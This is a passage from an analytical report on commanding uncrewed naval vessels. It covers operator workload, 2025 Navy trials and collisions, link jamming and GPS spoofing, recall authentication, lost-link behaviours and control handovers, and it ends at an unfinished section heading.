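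Better controls improved performance at least as much as adding a second boat reduced it. The redesign put the boats' forward video on the main screen, marked which boat the operator was controlling with a coloured border, and announced alarms aloud. Sailors drove with a game controller and could keep their eyes on the water. A fleet could therefore gain more from redesigning a poor display than from limiting each operator to one boat.

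The redesign did not solve the hardest problem, which was avoiding vessels that failed to appear on radar. Sailors using the new controls still missed half of these collision threats, but they avoided every one that both radar and video showed. Two sailors reported seeing the obstacle on video before they hit it, but they did nothing because the radar showed no contact to confirm it. The simulated boats lacked the automatic obstacle avoidance that newer boats have, so the collision figures are probably too high for newer boats with working sensors. But the researchers also assumed that operators were in no immediate danger and had no other manual tasks, which may not hold aboard a warship under attack.

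*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a civilian experiment in which 32 gamers and ship navigators supervised either one or three simulated vessels. In one part, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and in the other the participants had to detect the event themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time, and without a decision-support system. Gamers and navigators did about equally well, so experience at sea did not make up for the extra load.

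Sudden changes in the number of vehicles also make supervision harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to give the colour of one that vanished. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. A small decrease eased the workload somewhat, but people still tended to rate it at least as high as when the previous clip had already shown the smaller number. The task is much simpler than commanding boats, and software could spot a missing drone by itself, but the results suggest that an operator who suddenly inherits eight boats from a colleague will do worse than one who has had the same total all along.

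Robotics research reports larger numbers than these. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Differences in the tasks explain much of the gap. Olsen and Wood's users sent simulated robots to search for things, so delays in giving orders lost time, whereas a boat left waiting can hit something. For a navy planning to fight, two or three boats per operator is a safer starting point than ten unless the boats can reliably avoid collisions and manage on their own when no operator responds.

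### Fleet trials and two accidents in 2025

The US Navy tested control over a much longer distance from 16 to 24 April 2025, when U.S. 6th Fleet staff at a temporary operations centre in Naples controlled uncrewed boats off Troia, Portugal, about 2,000 kilometres away. Holloway (2025), in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, reports that the software, Vesuvius Spiral 2, let one operator manage several craft, and that the Navy plans to use it for air, surface and underwater vehicles together. The trial is good evidence that a fleet headquarters can control boats in another country. Holloway's account, which the Navy published, does not state how many craft each operator had, how often they needed help or what mistakes people made, so it cannot be used to check the fan-out estimate.

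That autumn, aerial and surface drones launched from a single ship, USS Cooperstown, sank the retired frigate USS Simpson. According to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), operations centres ashore coordinated the attack. The Simpson could neither shoot back nor jam the drones, so the operators' work was much like supervising vessels that are not under attack.

Two drone boats, one built by Saronic and the other by its rival BlackSea Technologies, collided during a test off California in July 2025, with no enemy involved. David Jeans of Reuters reported that one boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and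 riding up on a wave just before impact.

The operators may have concentrated on one boat and lost track of the other, but nobody has said publicly whether the same people were responsible for both. The moving boat should also have avoided a stationary one without help, or at least have stopped when another vessel in the test reported a fault. Either failure would undermine the long neglect times on which high fan-out depends.

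On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

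An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. The Pentagon has not published a cause for either accident, so it remains uncertain how much people and software each contributed.

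The towing accident also shows that a boat can need close attention even when it has no mission. An operator supervising several craft might reasonably ignore one under tow, but a stray command to it can injure someone. Disconnecting the engine before the tow would prevent that, whether a person or software sent the command.

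## How an enemy cuts the links and falsifies navigation

An operator who supervises several boats relies on a communications link, which carries orders out and reports back, and on satellite signals, which each boat uses to work out its position. If an enemy cuts the link, the operator loses touch with a boat that may still be doing its job. Falsifying the satellite signals can be worse, because the boat may go to the wrong place while its video and reports arrive as usual.

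### Four paths between commander and vessel

| Path | Range | Capacity | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | About 31 km from ship to boat | Live video | Negligible | The horizon and nearby jammers |
| Relay by aircraft or vessel | About 234 km from an aircraft to a boat | Live video, shared among boats | Slight, at each relay | Losing the relay cuts off every boat that depends on it |
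| Satellite | Nearly worldwide | Live video, shared with other users | Under 0.1 s from low orbit, about 0.5 s from geostationary orbit | Software, ground stations and suppliers that all users share |
| Sound under water | Usually up to tens of km | Short messages at long range | 0.67 s per km, each way | Very little data, and others can hear it |

The first two ranges come from the horizon rule, with a ship's antenna at 30 metres, a boat's at 4 metres and an aircraft at 3,000 metres.

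Relays extend radio beyond the horizon without a satellite. Engineers at the University of Maryland used a drone to pass signals to EMILY, a small robotic boat built for water rescues. In the 1990s the Office of Naval Research tested a much larger network, in which data could hop between ships, aircraft and shore stations half a dozen times. According to Booz Allen's *A Mesh Network for Joint Indo-Pacific Operations*, the Navy never deployed it because satellites were taking over. The Navy's dependence on satellites is therefore partly a choice. Comtech's *Pushing Distributed Maritime Operations Beyond the Current Scope* claims a link of over 70 miles from shore to a moving uncrewed vessel without a satellite, more than three times the direct range in the table. Comtech makes the radio, so an independent trial under jamming would be more convincing.

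Satellite links drop out even when they are working normally. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) measured Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, from passenger cabins. Most outages at sea were brief, but some lasted until the terminal's next scheduled switch to another satellite, which happens every 15 seconds. A boat at 35 knots covers 270 metres in 15 seconds. Passengers often noticed nothing because a cruise ship has several terminals and can stay connected when one fails, but a small boat with a single terminal would lose its connection.

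Links to submerged vehicles are far slower. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so a controller 10 kilometres from an uncrewed underwater vehicle waits more than 13 seconds for a reply. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives a typical data rate of 10 kilobits per second at distances of 5 to 100 kilometres. *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) describes a sea trial in which the modems sent only 100 bits per second and needed about 5 seconds between transmissions. At that rate, a 50-character order takes 4 seconds to send and a 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than two hours.

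A surface vessel can shorten the distance a message has to travel underwater. Naval Today's *US naval oceanographers test UUV communication capabilities* describes a demonstration in which a surface vessel relayed messages between a submerged vehicle and a shore station. An enemy could then cut the submerged vehicle's link to shore by jamming or sinking the surface vessel.

### The jamming ratio

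A jammer succeeds when its noise is strong enough, at the receiver, to hide the signal. In free space, the strength of a radio wave falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. The ratio of jamming to signal is therefore

J/S = (jammer power / signal power) × (signal distance / jammer distance)².

Suppose a helicopter flying at 300 metres controls a boat 40 kilometres away, while an enemy craft jams the boat from 10 kilometres. If both transmitters have the same power and antenna gain, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the boat is (40/10)², or 16 to 1. The jammer could therefore match the signal from a 100-watt controller with about 6 watts.

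Each direction of the link needs its own calculation. If the jammer is on the far side of the boat, it is 50 kilometres from the helicopter, and the ratio for video coming back is only (40/50)², or 0.64, provided the boat transmits at the same power. The operator might therefore still receive the boat's video after the boat has stopped receiving orders.

With illustrative figures, three defences change the ratio at the boat as follows:

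| Change | J/S at the boat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Frequency hopping over 100 channels | 0.16 |
| Receiving antenna 100 times more sensitive towards the controller than towards the jammer | 0.16 |
| Relay 5 km from the boat | 0.25 |

With frequency hopping, both radios switch channels many times a second in a secret order. A jammer that cannot follow must either spread its power over all the channels or concentrate on a few. If it spreads its power over 100 channels, each gets only a hundredth. If it concentrates on a few, it destroys only part of each message, which error-correcting codes can often repair. Hopping protects short messages better than video, which needs much more of the available spectrum, so a link too badly jammed to carry video may still carry an order to turn back.

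A directional antenna fails when the jammer and the controller lie in the same direction. On a small boat, it also has to keep pointing at the controller as the hull rolls. A relay helps the boat, but the relay's own receiver also needs protection from jamming. If the relay is 35 kilometres from the helicopter and 15 from the jammer, the ratio is 5.4 to 1 in the jammer's favour. A directional antenna would work well there because the helicopter and the jammer are on opposite sides of the relay.

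Real links don't exactly follow the free-space formula, because waves reflect off the sea and a low antenna may lose the signal well before the horizon. But the formula's main conclusion still holds, because an attack boat has to approach the enemy and move away from its controller, and both changes favour the jammer.

### Silence by choice

A commander may cut the link before the enemy does by ordering emission control, which restricts or switches off radios and radars so that an enemy cannot use their transmissions to find the ships. Two receivers some distance apart can locate a ship by each measuring the direction of its transmission and finding where the two bearings cross. At 100 kilometres, a bearing accurate to within one degree either way narrows the ship's position to a strip about 3.5 kilometres wide, small enough for aircraft or missiles to search.

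A boat can receive orders without transmitting, so a shore station or a satellite can still direct it while the whole strike group keeps radio silence. But the boat cannot acknowledge an order, and its controller cannot tell whether it is carrying the order out, is being jammed or has sunk. A human "on the loop" therefore loses the chance to correct a mistake.

A picket's purpose is to report, which is hard to do under radio silence. One answer is to let an uncrewed picket use its radar and radio while the crewed ships only listen. This reveals the position of a vessel with nobody aboard, and the ships still receive the warning. To give the picket a new order, however, the ships must transmit, pass the order through someone farther away, or wait.

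Millar says the mission of the US Navy's USV Squadron 7 includes working with limited or denied bandwidth. This is an aim rather than a test result, but it shows that the Navy does not expect its operators to have continuous contact with their boats. When a boat loses its link, it depends on the response its operators programmed until contact returns.

### Starlink failures without an enemy

During US Navy tests off California in 2025, a link failed without an attack, which makes the tests a natural experiment in losing one. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (MarineLink, 2026) is a Reuters investigation based partly on internal Navy documents.

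In April, Starlink's connection was unreliable when the Navy ran several uncrewed boats and flying drones at once. According to a Navy safety report, the cause was the amount of data needed to control them, and Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Extra boats can therefore overload the link as well as the operator. The report also identified problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat, which suggests that having other equipment did not guarantee a working backup.

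A global Starlink outage, unrelated to the Navy's own traffic, caused the August failure. It left two dozen uncrewed boats floating off the coast and stopped the test for almost an hour. In the preceding weeks, intermittent connections had disrupted another series of tests, and the Navy did not immediately know why.

Even after the connection returns, people have to check the boats. If each check takes 1.5 minutes, a single operator needs 36 minutes to check 24 boats.

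Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute argued that the benefits of Starlink, a cheap, commercially available service, outweigh the risk of an outage during military operations. He told Reuters that users accept its weaknesses in return for a connection almost everywhere. Clark's argument is sound for accidental failures. If Starlink failed for an hour once a year at random, the chance of the failure starting during a particular one-hour battle would be about 1 in 8,760, whereas a Navy without Starlink would lose some benefit every day.

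An enemy able to cause an outage would time it for the battle, so the rarity of accidental outages is a poor guide to the risk in war. Destroying enough satellites to cause one would be very hard, since Starlink has close to 10,000. But the August outage was worldwide, so the satellites presumably depend on something in common that failed, and a cyberattack might reach it. An enemy could also jam the terminals in one area. The supplier could cut off access too. Reuters had earlier reported that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off access for Ukrainian troops during an offensive.

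Ukraine's experience is also the best evidence for Clark's argument. Its attack boats have sunk ships while relying on satellite links that Russia has every reason to disrupt. Using Starlink as the normal link is therefore sensible, but a fleet that cannot fight without it takes a different and much larger risk. The Navy could measure that risk cheaply by switching Starlink off without warning during an exercise.

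### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam than most command links because its signals come from so far away. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so with a jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver, the distance term in the jamming ratio is (20,200/20)², or about a million. The coding of GPS signals lets a receiver tolerate some jamming, but far less than a million to one.

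Jamming usually makes a receiver lose its position and raise an alarm, whereas a spoofed receiver accepts false signals and displays a false position with no obvious fault. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which studied suspected spoofing in the Baltic and elsewhere, notes that jamming a large area generally takes much more power than spoofing it. Noise has to drown out the real signal completely, while a false signal only has to make the receiver track it instead of the real one.

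The most detailed recent measurements at sea come from the Baltic. *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025), by GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University, reports data from a detector on a ship that worked off Gdańsk, about 55 to 60 kilometres from the coast of Kaliningrad, a Russian enclave. In the major episodes, somebody forged GPS signals while jamming the European, Russian and Chinese satellite systems, which stops a receiver from checking GPS against them. Between the evening of 1 July and the morning of 3 July 2025, the detector recorded almost 31 hours of strong interference in three long episodes.

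The same interference was about 30 times stronger offshore than in port, so monitoring from land can badly underestimate what a vessel faces. GPSPATRON has a commercial interest because it sells interference detectors, but the basic finding agrees with independent work. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the reported positions of more than 367,000 vessels for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots or sudden jumps of more than 5 kilometres. They found 31 persistent hotspots, including several in the Baltic and the Black Sea, and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them. Their method misses small displacements, so the real extent is probably greater.

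Interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the day the war began, and made some appear to be at airports and a nuclear power plant, according to Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). By 3 May, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) described the interference as sporadic and below its March level. It evidently rose again, since an expert told the British parliament that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June (The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026).

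UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that Iran did not cause all of the interference, and that Gulf states may have been disrupting satellite navigation in their own waters to divert Iranian drones. A navy operating uncrewed vessels nearby could therefore lose satellite navigation because of a friendly state's air defences, and would need to coordinate with that state as well as resist the enemy.

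These counts cover mostly merchant ships with civilian receivers. Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which are much harder to forge, although a strong jammer can still block them. The Corsairs' rescue off Oman and strike on Bandar Abbas show that uncrewed vessels can do useful work in the region, but CENTCOM has not explained how the boats navigated or whether they encountered jamming.

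The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Spoofing is the most likely explanation, although Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's owner had not confirmed the cause. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks at the same place five months earlier. The ship had a crew who could look outside, whereas an uncrewed vessel has only its other sensors and an operator who may be watching several boats.

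Attacks on navigation can also weaken the command link. Radios that hop between channels need closely matched clocks, and many systems get the time from GPS. Radios with good internal clocks can keep working for a while without it. A navy that tests radio jamming and GPS jamming on separate days could miss their combined effect.

### Navigating without satellites

PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that in October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, by eye, by the stars and by dead reckoning. Dead reckoning means starting from the last known position and adding the distance and direction travelled since. On an uncrewed vessel, software has to carry out all of these methods.

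Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so jamming does not affect them, but their errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the calculated position about 180 metres out after 10 minutes. Adding a speed log slows the growth of the position error. *Design and Experimental Validation of an Autonomous USV for Sensor Fusion-Based Navigation* (Cohen-Salmon and Klein, 2025) describes a test vessel built with inertial sensors and two kinds of log. One of these, a Doppler log, can measure speed over the seabed where the water is shallow enough. In deeper water, a log measures speed through the water, which does not include drift caused by current.

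The effect of a steady one-knot current that the vessel fails to measure depends on how long the interference lasts:

| Interference | Duration | Error from the current |
|---|---|---|
| Median episode found by Raymaker and colleagues | 40 min | 0.7 nautical miles |
| Typical event in the Gulf, early March 2026 | 3–4 h | 3–4 nautical miles |
| Longest single episode off Gdańsk, July 2025 | 11 h 40 min | About 12 nautical miles |

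The last figure is close to a worst case, because tidal currents reverse and a moving vessel may leave the affected area. An error of 0.7 nautical miles is tolerable in open ocean but could put a boat aground near a coast.

Radar can remove the accumulated error by measuring the distance to a known headland or buoy. It can also guide a boat directly to another vessel. *Drone Carrier* (2025) describes a test near Abu Dhabi in which the team removed every GPS antenna, and an uncrewed vessel used radar to find and approach a target among seven other vessels. The test area covered only 3 square kilometres. Radar is also little help for fixing a position far from land, and using it breaks radio silence.

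Cameras emit no signal that could reveal their position. In *Long-Range Vision-Based UAV-assisted Localization for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2024), a drone's camera located an uncrewed boat with an average error of 2.76 metres and a maximum of 4.76 metres. *AUSLUN* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a drone hovering near the coast to guide a boat towards a stationary vessel. Both methods need a drone that knows its own position and can send data to the boat, so jamming that link could defeat them, and fog would block the camera's view.

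Seahawk is the vessel that matters most to the US Navy at present, and the public evidence that it can navigate without GPS is a manufacturer's claim. Leidos says that Seahawk can keep navigating when GPS is temporarily unavailable, according to the Berliner Zeitung, which gives no drift rate or time limit. The claim is plausible, since a vessel of Seahawk's size has room for good inertial sensors and radar, but "temporarily" could mean ten minutes or two days.

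The drift rate also determines how well a vessel can detect spoofing. Software can easily reject a sudden jump of 150 kilometres, like one off Gdynia in 2025. But if a vessel's own estimate may be off by a nautical mile after an hour, a spoofer can move the false position by half a mile in that hour without clearly contradicting that estimate. The best protection near land is an occasional radar or camera fix, even when GPS appears to be working.

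## Recalling, regrouping and losing uncrewed vessels

A commander may want to recall a vessel because its navigation looks wrong, its target has changed or a ceasefire has begun. For a crewed ship, a short radio message is enough, and the captain works out how to obey it. On an uncrewed vessel, software has to determine how to carry out the order, which has to arrive over links that an enemy may be jamming.

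### A recall, step by step

Suppose a destroyer has sent three armed boats towards an enemy harbour, and its captain learns that a hospital ship has anchored beside the target. Recalling the boats takes seven steps:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An officer concludes that the boats must turn back | The news comes late, or the officer hesitates |
| Authorised order | Someone with authority over the mission issues the recall | Two commanders disagree, or the right one is out of contact |
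| Transmission | The message reaches each boat | Jamming, an outage or the horizon blocks it |
| Authentication | The boat's software checks that the order is genuine and new | The software accepts a false order or rejects a real one |
| Check against present state | The software checks that the boat can safely obey | The order assumes an old position, fuel level or task |
| Execution | The boat returns or holds | The engine fails, fuel runs out or false navigation misleads it |
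| Acknowledgement | The boat reports that it has obeyed | The reply never arrives, or radio silence forbids it |

The decision to recall an uncrewed vessel can go wrong even when communications are perfect. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, describes an uncrewed vessel whose mission went on too long because commercial considerations outweighed weather risks that the operations team understood but the commercial team did not. A naval staff could make the same mistake if the people who want the surveillance outrank those who know the boat's limits.

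Authentication has to stop both forged and replayed recalls. To stop forgeries, the boat's software can reject any recall without a code that only a holder of the navy's secret key could have calculated for that message. A replayed recall is a genuine one that an enemy has recorded and transmitted again later, so its code is correct. To catch replays, the navy can number its orders and have the software refuse any number it has already accepted, or give each order an expiry time. Expiry times depend on the boat's clock, which an attack on satellite navigation can disrupt.

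Strict checks may cause a boat with an out-of-date key to reject a real recall. For boats on their way to attack, a navy could reasonably accept a recall on weaker evidence than it demands for an order to fire, because losing a mission is less serious than a mistaken attack that can kill people. It would be unwise to do the same for a picket, since a false recall would remove the early warning that a crewed ship relies on.

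Checking an order against the boat's present state matters because the sender may have outdated information. If a recall had reached the Corsair off Oman while it was carrying two soldiers, the boat should have finished the rescue before obeying. A recall may also be unable to bring back a missile that a boat has already launched.

Recalling a submerged vehicle can take much longer, because the order may have to wait until the vehicle next surfaces. A surface relay can shorten the wait, and NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, described a project to send new mission orders that way. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a more recent British idea, in which four-foot sailing drones would form a passive network to pick up acoustic signals from submerged vehicles. If the drones only listen, they can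 relay a vehicle's reports but not a recall order.

### The two-generals result

Acknowledgements help, but no number of them can make both sides certain that they agree. Suppose the destroyer and a shore team controlling the boats plan to attack the harbour together at 09:00, and an attack by either alone would fail. The destroyer's captain sends the time but cannot rely on the shore team until a reply arrives. The shore team cannot be sure that its reply arrived until the captain confirms it. The captain then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

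Computer scientists published a proof in 1975 that no fixed exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that two sides either both attack or both hold back. The proof assumes that such an exchange exists. The sender of the last message never learns whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The receiver must therefore also attack either way, or the sender might attack alone. The two sides can then drop the last message, since it changes nothing. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until no messages remain. The two sides would then be attacking at an agreed time without ever having communicated, which is absurd.

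A recall usually needs less than this. A boat can turn back as soon as it receives the order, whether or not its acknowledgement reaches the destroyer. If the acknowledgement does arrive, the captain knows the boat received the recall. The result matters more when the destroyer and its boats must change their actions together. For example, the destroyer can safely fire on every small craft coming from the harbour only if its own boats are set to return by another route.

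A navy can, however, decide in advance what the boats will do if they receive no message. If they attack unless recalled, one lost message could cause an explosion beside the hospital ship. If they wait 10 miles out until they receive a go-ahead, a lost message only cancels the attack. Waiting is safer for bystanders, but it also lets the enemy prevent the attack by jamming.

### Ten attempts to recall three boats

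Repeating an order cannot produce certainty, but it can greatly improve the odds. If each attempt has probability *p* of reaching a boat and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the destroyer can make ten recall attempts before the boats reach the point of no return, and each attempt has a 20% chance of reaching a given boat. All ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the captain has about an 89% chance of recalling that boat. The chance of recalling all three is (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³, or about 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that at least one armed boat carries on.

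Ten attempts at 30-second intervals also take four and a half minutes from first to last, and a boat at 35 knots covers 2.6 nautical miles in that time. The captain therefore has to decide while the boat is at least that far from the point of no return, and farther if it needs room to turn.

Even when the recall works, the captain often won't know it. If the boat acknowledges every order it receives, and each acknowledgement also has a 20% chance of getting through, an attempt produces an acknowledgement 4% of the time. Ten attempts produce at least one 34% of the time. If the captain hears nothing after all ten, the boat still has an 84% chance of having received the recall, so silence is weak evidence that it is still attacking.

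The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is false when all the boats use one satellite network and that network fails. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the satellite link works for every attempt to every boat, and an 80% chance that it works for none. Ten attempts are then no better than one, and the chance of recalling all three boats falls from 71% to 20%. The Starlink outage in August 2025 lasted almost an hour, so repeating an order over that network for five minutes could have achieved nothing.

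A milder example shows why a separate route is worth more than extra attempts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the satellite network is down throughout, and otherwise each attempt works 20% of the time:

| Attempts | One boat recalled | All three recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by satellite, no risk of a shared outage | 89% | 71% |
| 10 by satellite | 80% | 64% |
| 30 by satellite | 90% | 90% |
| 10 by satellite and 10 by a separate radio | 98% | 94% |

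The chance of success cannot rise above 90%, however often the captain repeats the order by satellite. Adding a separate radio raises it above 90% with fewer attempts in total. The figures assume that nothing disables both routes, but a jammer close to the boats might.

### Deciding that the link has gone

A vessel's software also needs a rule for deciding when it has lost contact. Many control stations send a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and the software treats the link as lost if none arrives within a set time. If that time is too long, the vessel carries on without supervision after losing contact, but if it is too short, a brief interruption triggers the lost-link behaviour, meaning whatever the operators programmed the vessel to do when contact stops.

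Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy* that engineers often choose the limit by guesswork. To get better data, the team tested a military radio link between a beach in Virginia and a boat up to 7 miles away. Light traffic, similar to heartbeats and steering commands, lost about 0.002% of its packets. With a heavier stream, losses at 7 miles rose to almost 4.7% when a cargo ship briefly blocked the line of sight. The sea was calm, the boat was stationary and nobody was jamming the link, so these figures are close to the best a fleet could expect from that radio.

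Suppose, pessimistically, that a boat should receive one heartbeat every second but loses 4.7% of them at random. If the software declares the link lost after three missed heartbeats in a row, it will raise a false alarm about every three hours. If it waits for five, it will raise one about every 53 days. But a passing ship blocks several heartbeats in a row, and so does a Starlink terminal waiting up to 15 seconds for its next satellite. A limit of 30 seconds would tolerate both in most cases, but a boat at 35 knots would travel 540 metres before it reacted.

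### Stop, loiter, return, continue or disable

Operators can choose among five basic lost-link behaviours:

| Behaviour | What it protects | What an enemy gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | People and ships ahead of the vessel | A stationary vessel that is easy to hit or tow away |
| Loiter | The vessel's place near its task, in case contact returns | A vessel that burns fuel in a predictable place |
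| Return | The vessel and the data aboard | A gap in the formation, and perhaps a trail to the host ship |
| Continue | The mission | A vessel that nobody can correct if its orders or position are wrong |
| Disable itself | Secrets aboard, and bystanders if the weapons become safe | The loss of a vessel without having to sink it |

An enemy who knows what a vessel is set to do when it loses contact can trigger that behaviour by jamming, so operators have good reason to keep the settings secret and vary them between missions. They can also combine behaviours. For example, a vessel might loiter for 10 minutes, try its other radios, then go home, and erase its data only if somebody tries to capture it.

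For an unarmed vessel in open water, continuing is often the best choice. A picket that has lost one link can keep watching and report over another, and a survey vessel can finish its route. Melon Robotics, an online engineering guide, gives similar advice for underwater vehicles in well-known waters, with a planned time to surface and restore contact. It recommends holding position only for vehicles that can hover and for short interruptions. Returning home requires reliable navigation, so it's a poor choice if an enemy is attacking satellite signals as well as the link. Even stopping can make a boat a hazard to others, as the collision off California in July 2025 showed.

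An armed vessel needs separate rules for its engine and its weapons. When the link fails, its software can make the weapons safe and still steer the vessel home. From 2012 until January 2023, Pentagon policy explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing new targets after losing contact. The current Department of Defense directive omits the explicit ban. Designers now have to infer it from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which preserves most of its effect. The directive also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, which only the vessel's own software can do when no link works.

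An explosive boat is harder to deal with because the boat is the weapon. Some flying weapons already continue after they lose contact. Just Security cites the Switchblade 600, which can pursue a target an operator has already selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. The military case for continuing without contact is strong, since jamming is usually worst near the target, and a boat that turned back whenever it lost contact could rarely reach a well-defended ship.

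The main objection to letting an explosive boat continue its attack after losing contact is that the target may change. A warship may move and a ferry may take its place, whereas the repair yard at Bandar Abbas stays where it is. At 35 knots, the last 5 nautical miles take almost nine minutes, which is long enough for another ship to cross the boat's path. It would therefore be reasonable to let the boat continue towards a fixed target, or towards a ship for a minute or two after contact fails. Otherwise, it should turn away and make its explosives safe.

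International law offers a model for making a lost vessel safe. A Hague convention of 1907 requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. Lawyers could argue over whether either rule covers an explosive boat, but it poses the same danger to passing ships.

### When the controlling ship is sunk or silent

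Lost-link settings control what an uncrewed vessel does in the first minutes after it loses contact, but if the ship controlling a group sinks, someone else must take charge of the group. After the Theodore Roosevelt sailed with an uncrewed vessel in 2026, Shephard raised the question of who would take over. It also reported Admiral Caudle's warning that repeating Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At such distances, the only ships close enough to take over may be under the same attack.

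The simplest arrangement is a list of named successors, for example a second destroyer, then a frigate, then a station ashore. The list settles who takes over but not when, which is hard to judge because a sunk ship and a ship keeping radio silence look the same from a distance. If the second destroyer takes control while the first is only silent, the boats may receive conflicting orders when the first transmits again. Command by negation encourages officers to take the initiative when they hear nothing, which makes such an overlap more likely.

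Authority that expires can prevent the overlap. Suppose the first destroyer must renew its control every 10 minutes. If the boats receive no renewal in time, they stop accepting that ship's orders, and the second destroyer may take over a few seconds later, to allow for differences between clocks. Neither crew needs to know what happened to the other ship. The drawback is a gap of up to 10 minutes, in which a boat at 14 knots travels 2.3 nautical miles under its last instructions. A shorter renewal period narrows the gap but requires more frequent transmissions, so a ship can't renew its authority every few minutes and also keep radio silence. A captain who plans to go silent should hand over control first.

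A rendezvous agreed in advance helps when no successor can reach the group. Each vessel stores a place and time to meet, and once the vessels are within a few miles of each other, short-range radios may work again despite the jamming. The plan fails if falsified navigation data sends the vessels to different places. It also becomes dangerous if the enemy captures a vessel with the location in its memory, so the navy needs alternative meeting points and a way to cancel the original.

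The vessels' software can also coordinate without a controller, usually by majority. In a group of five, any three that remain in contact can agree on a leader and divide the work. If jamming splits the group into three and two, the three carry on and the two fall back on their lost-link behaviour, so there are never two leaders. But if the group splits into two, two and one, none of the parts has the majority needed to agree on a leader.

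Unfinished orders are harder to settle. Suppose the controlling ship sinks while sending an order to attack, and one boat disappears at the same time. The other boats cannot determine whether the missing boat received the order and is now attacking. The group needs a rule fixed in advance. The safest rule for bystanders is to cancel any order that the group has not fully confirmed, though this may leave the missing boat attacking alone.

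A faulty or captured boat can do more damage by sending different messages to different neighbours. Unless the messages carry signatures that the others can check, a group needs at least four boats to agree reliably when one of them does this. This kind of coordination works well for dividing up search areas or choosing a route home, but it is a poor way to decide whether to fire, because boats with the same software and the same false picture will agree on the same mistake.

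### Handing over control across the Atlantic

The best public evidence on handovers comes from Lightfish, a small solar-powered vessel that crossed from South Carolina to Portugal between 30 June and 9 September 2025. *Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) reports that US Navy numbered fleets passed control of it to one another at least twice a day so that staff on different sides of the ocean could take turns. That implies about 140 handovers during the crossing, which is good evidence that headquarters can routinely transfer control across regional boundaries.

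Hagen's account of the crossing is weak evidence about how well one controller could take over from another in battle. The sending and receiving controllers planned each handover, and Hagen mentions no enemy interference and gives no count of failed or late transfers. The vessel averaged little more than 2 miles an hour over 4,000 miles, so an extra half hour in a handover would have mattered little. Holloway's account of the Naples trial doesn't describe anyone taking over from a controller who had vanished either. The Navy could test this at little cost by ordering a controlling ship to drop out of an exercise without warning.

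### The Saildrones of 2022

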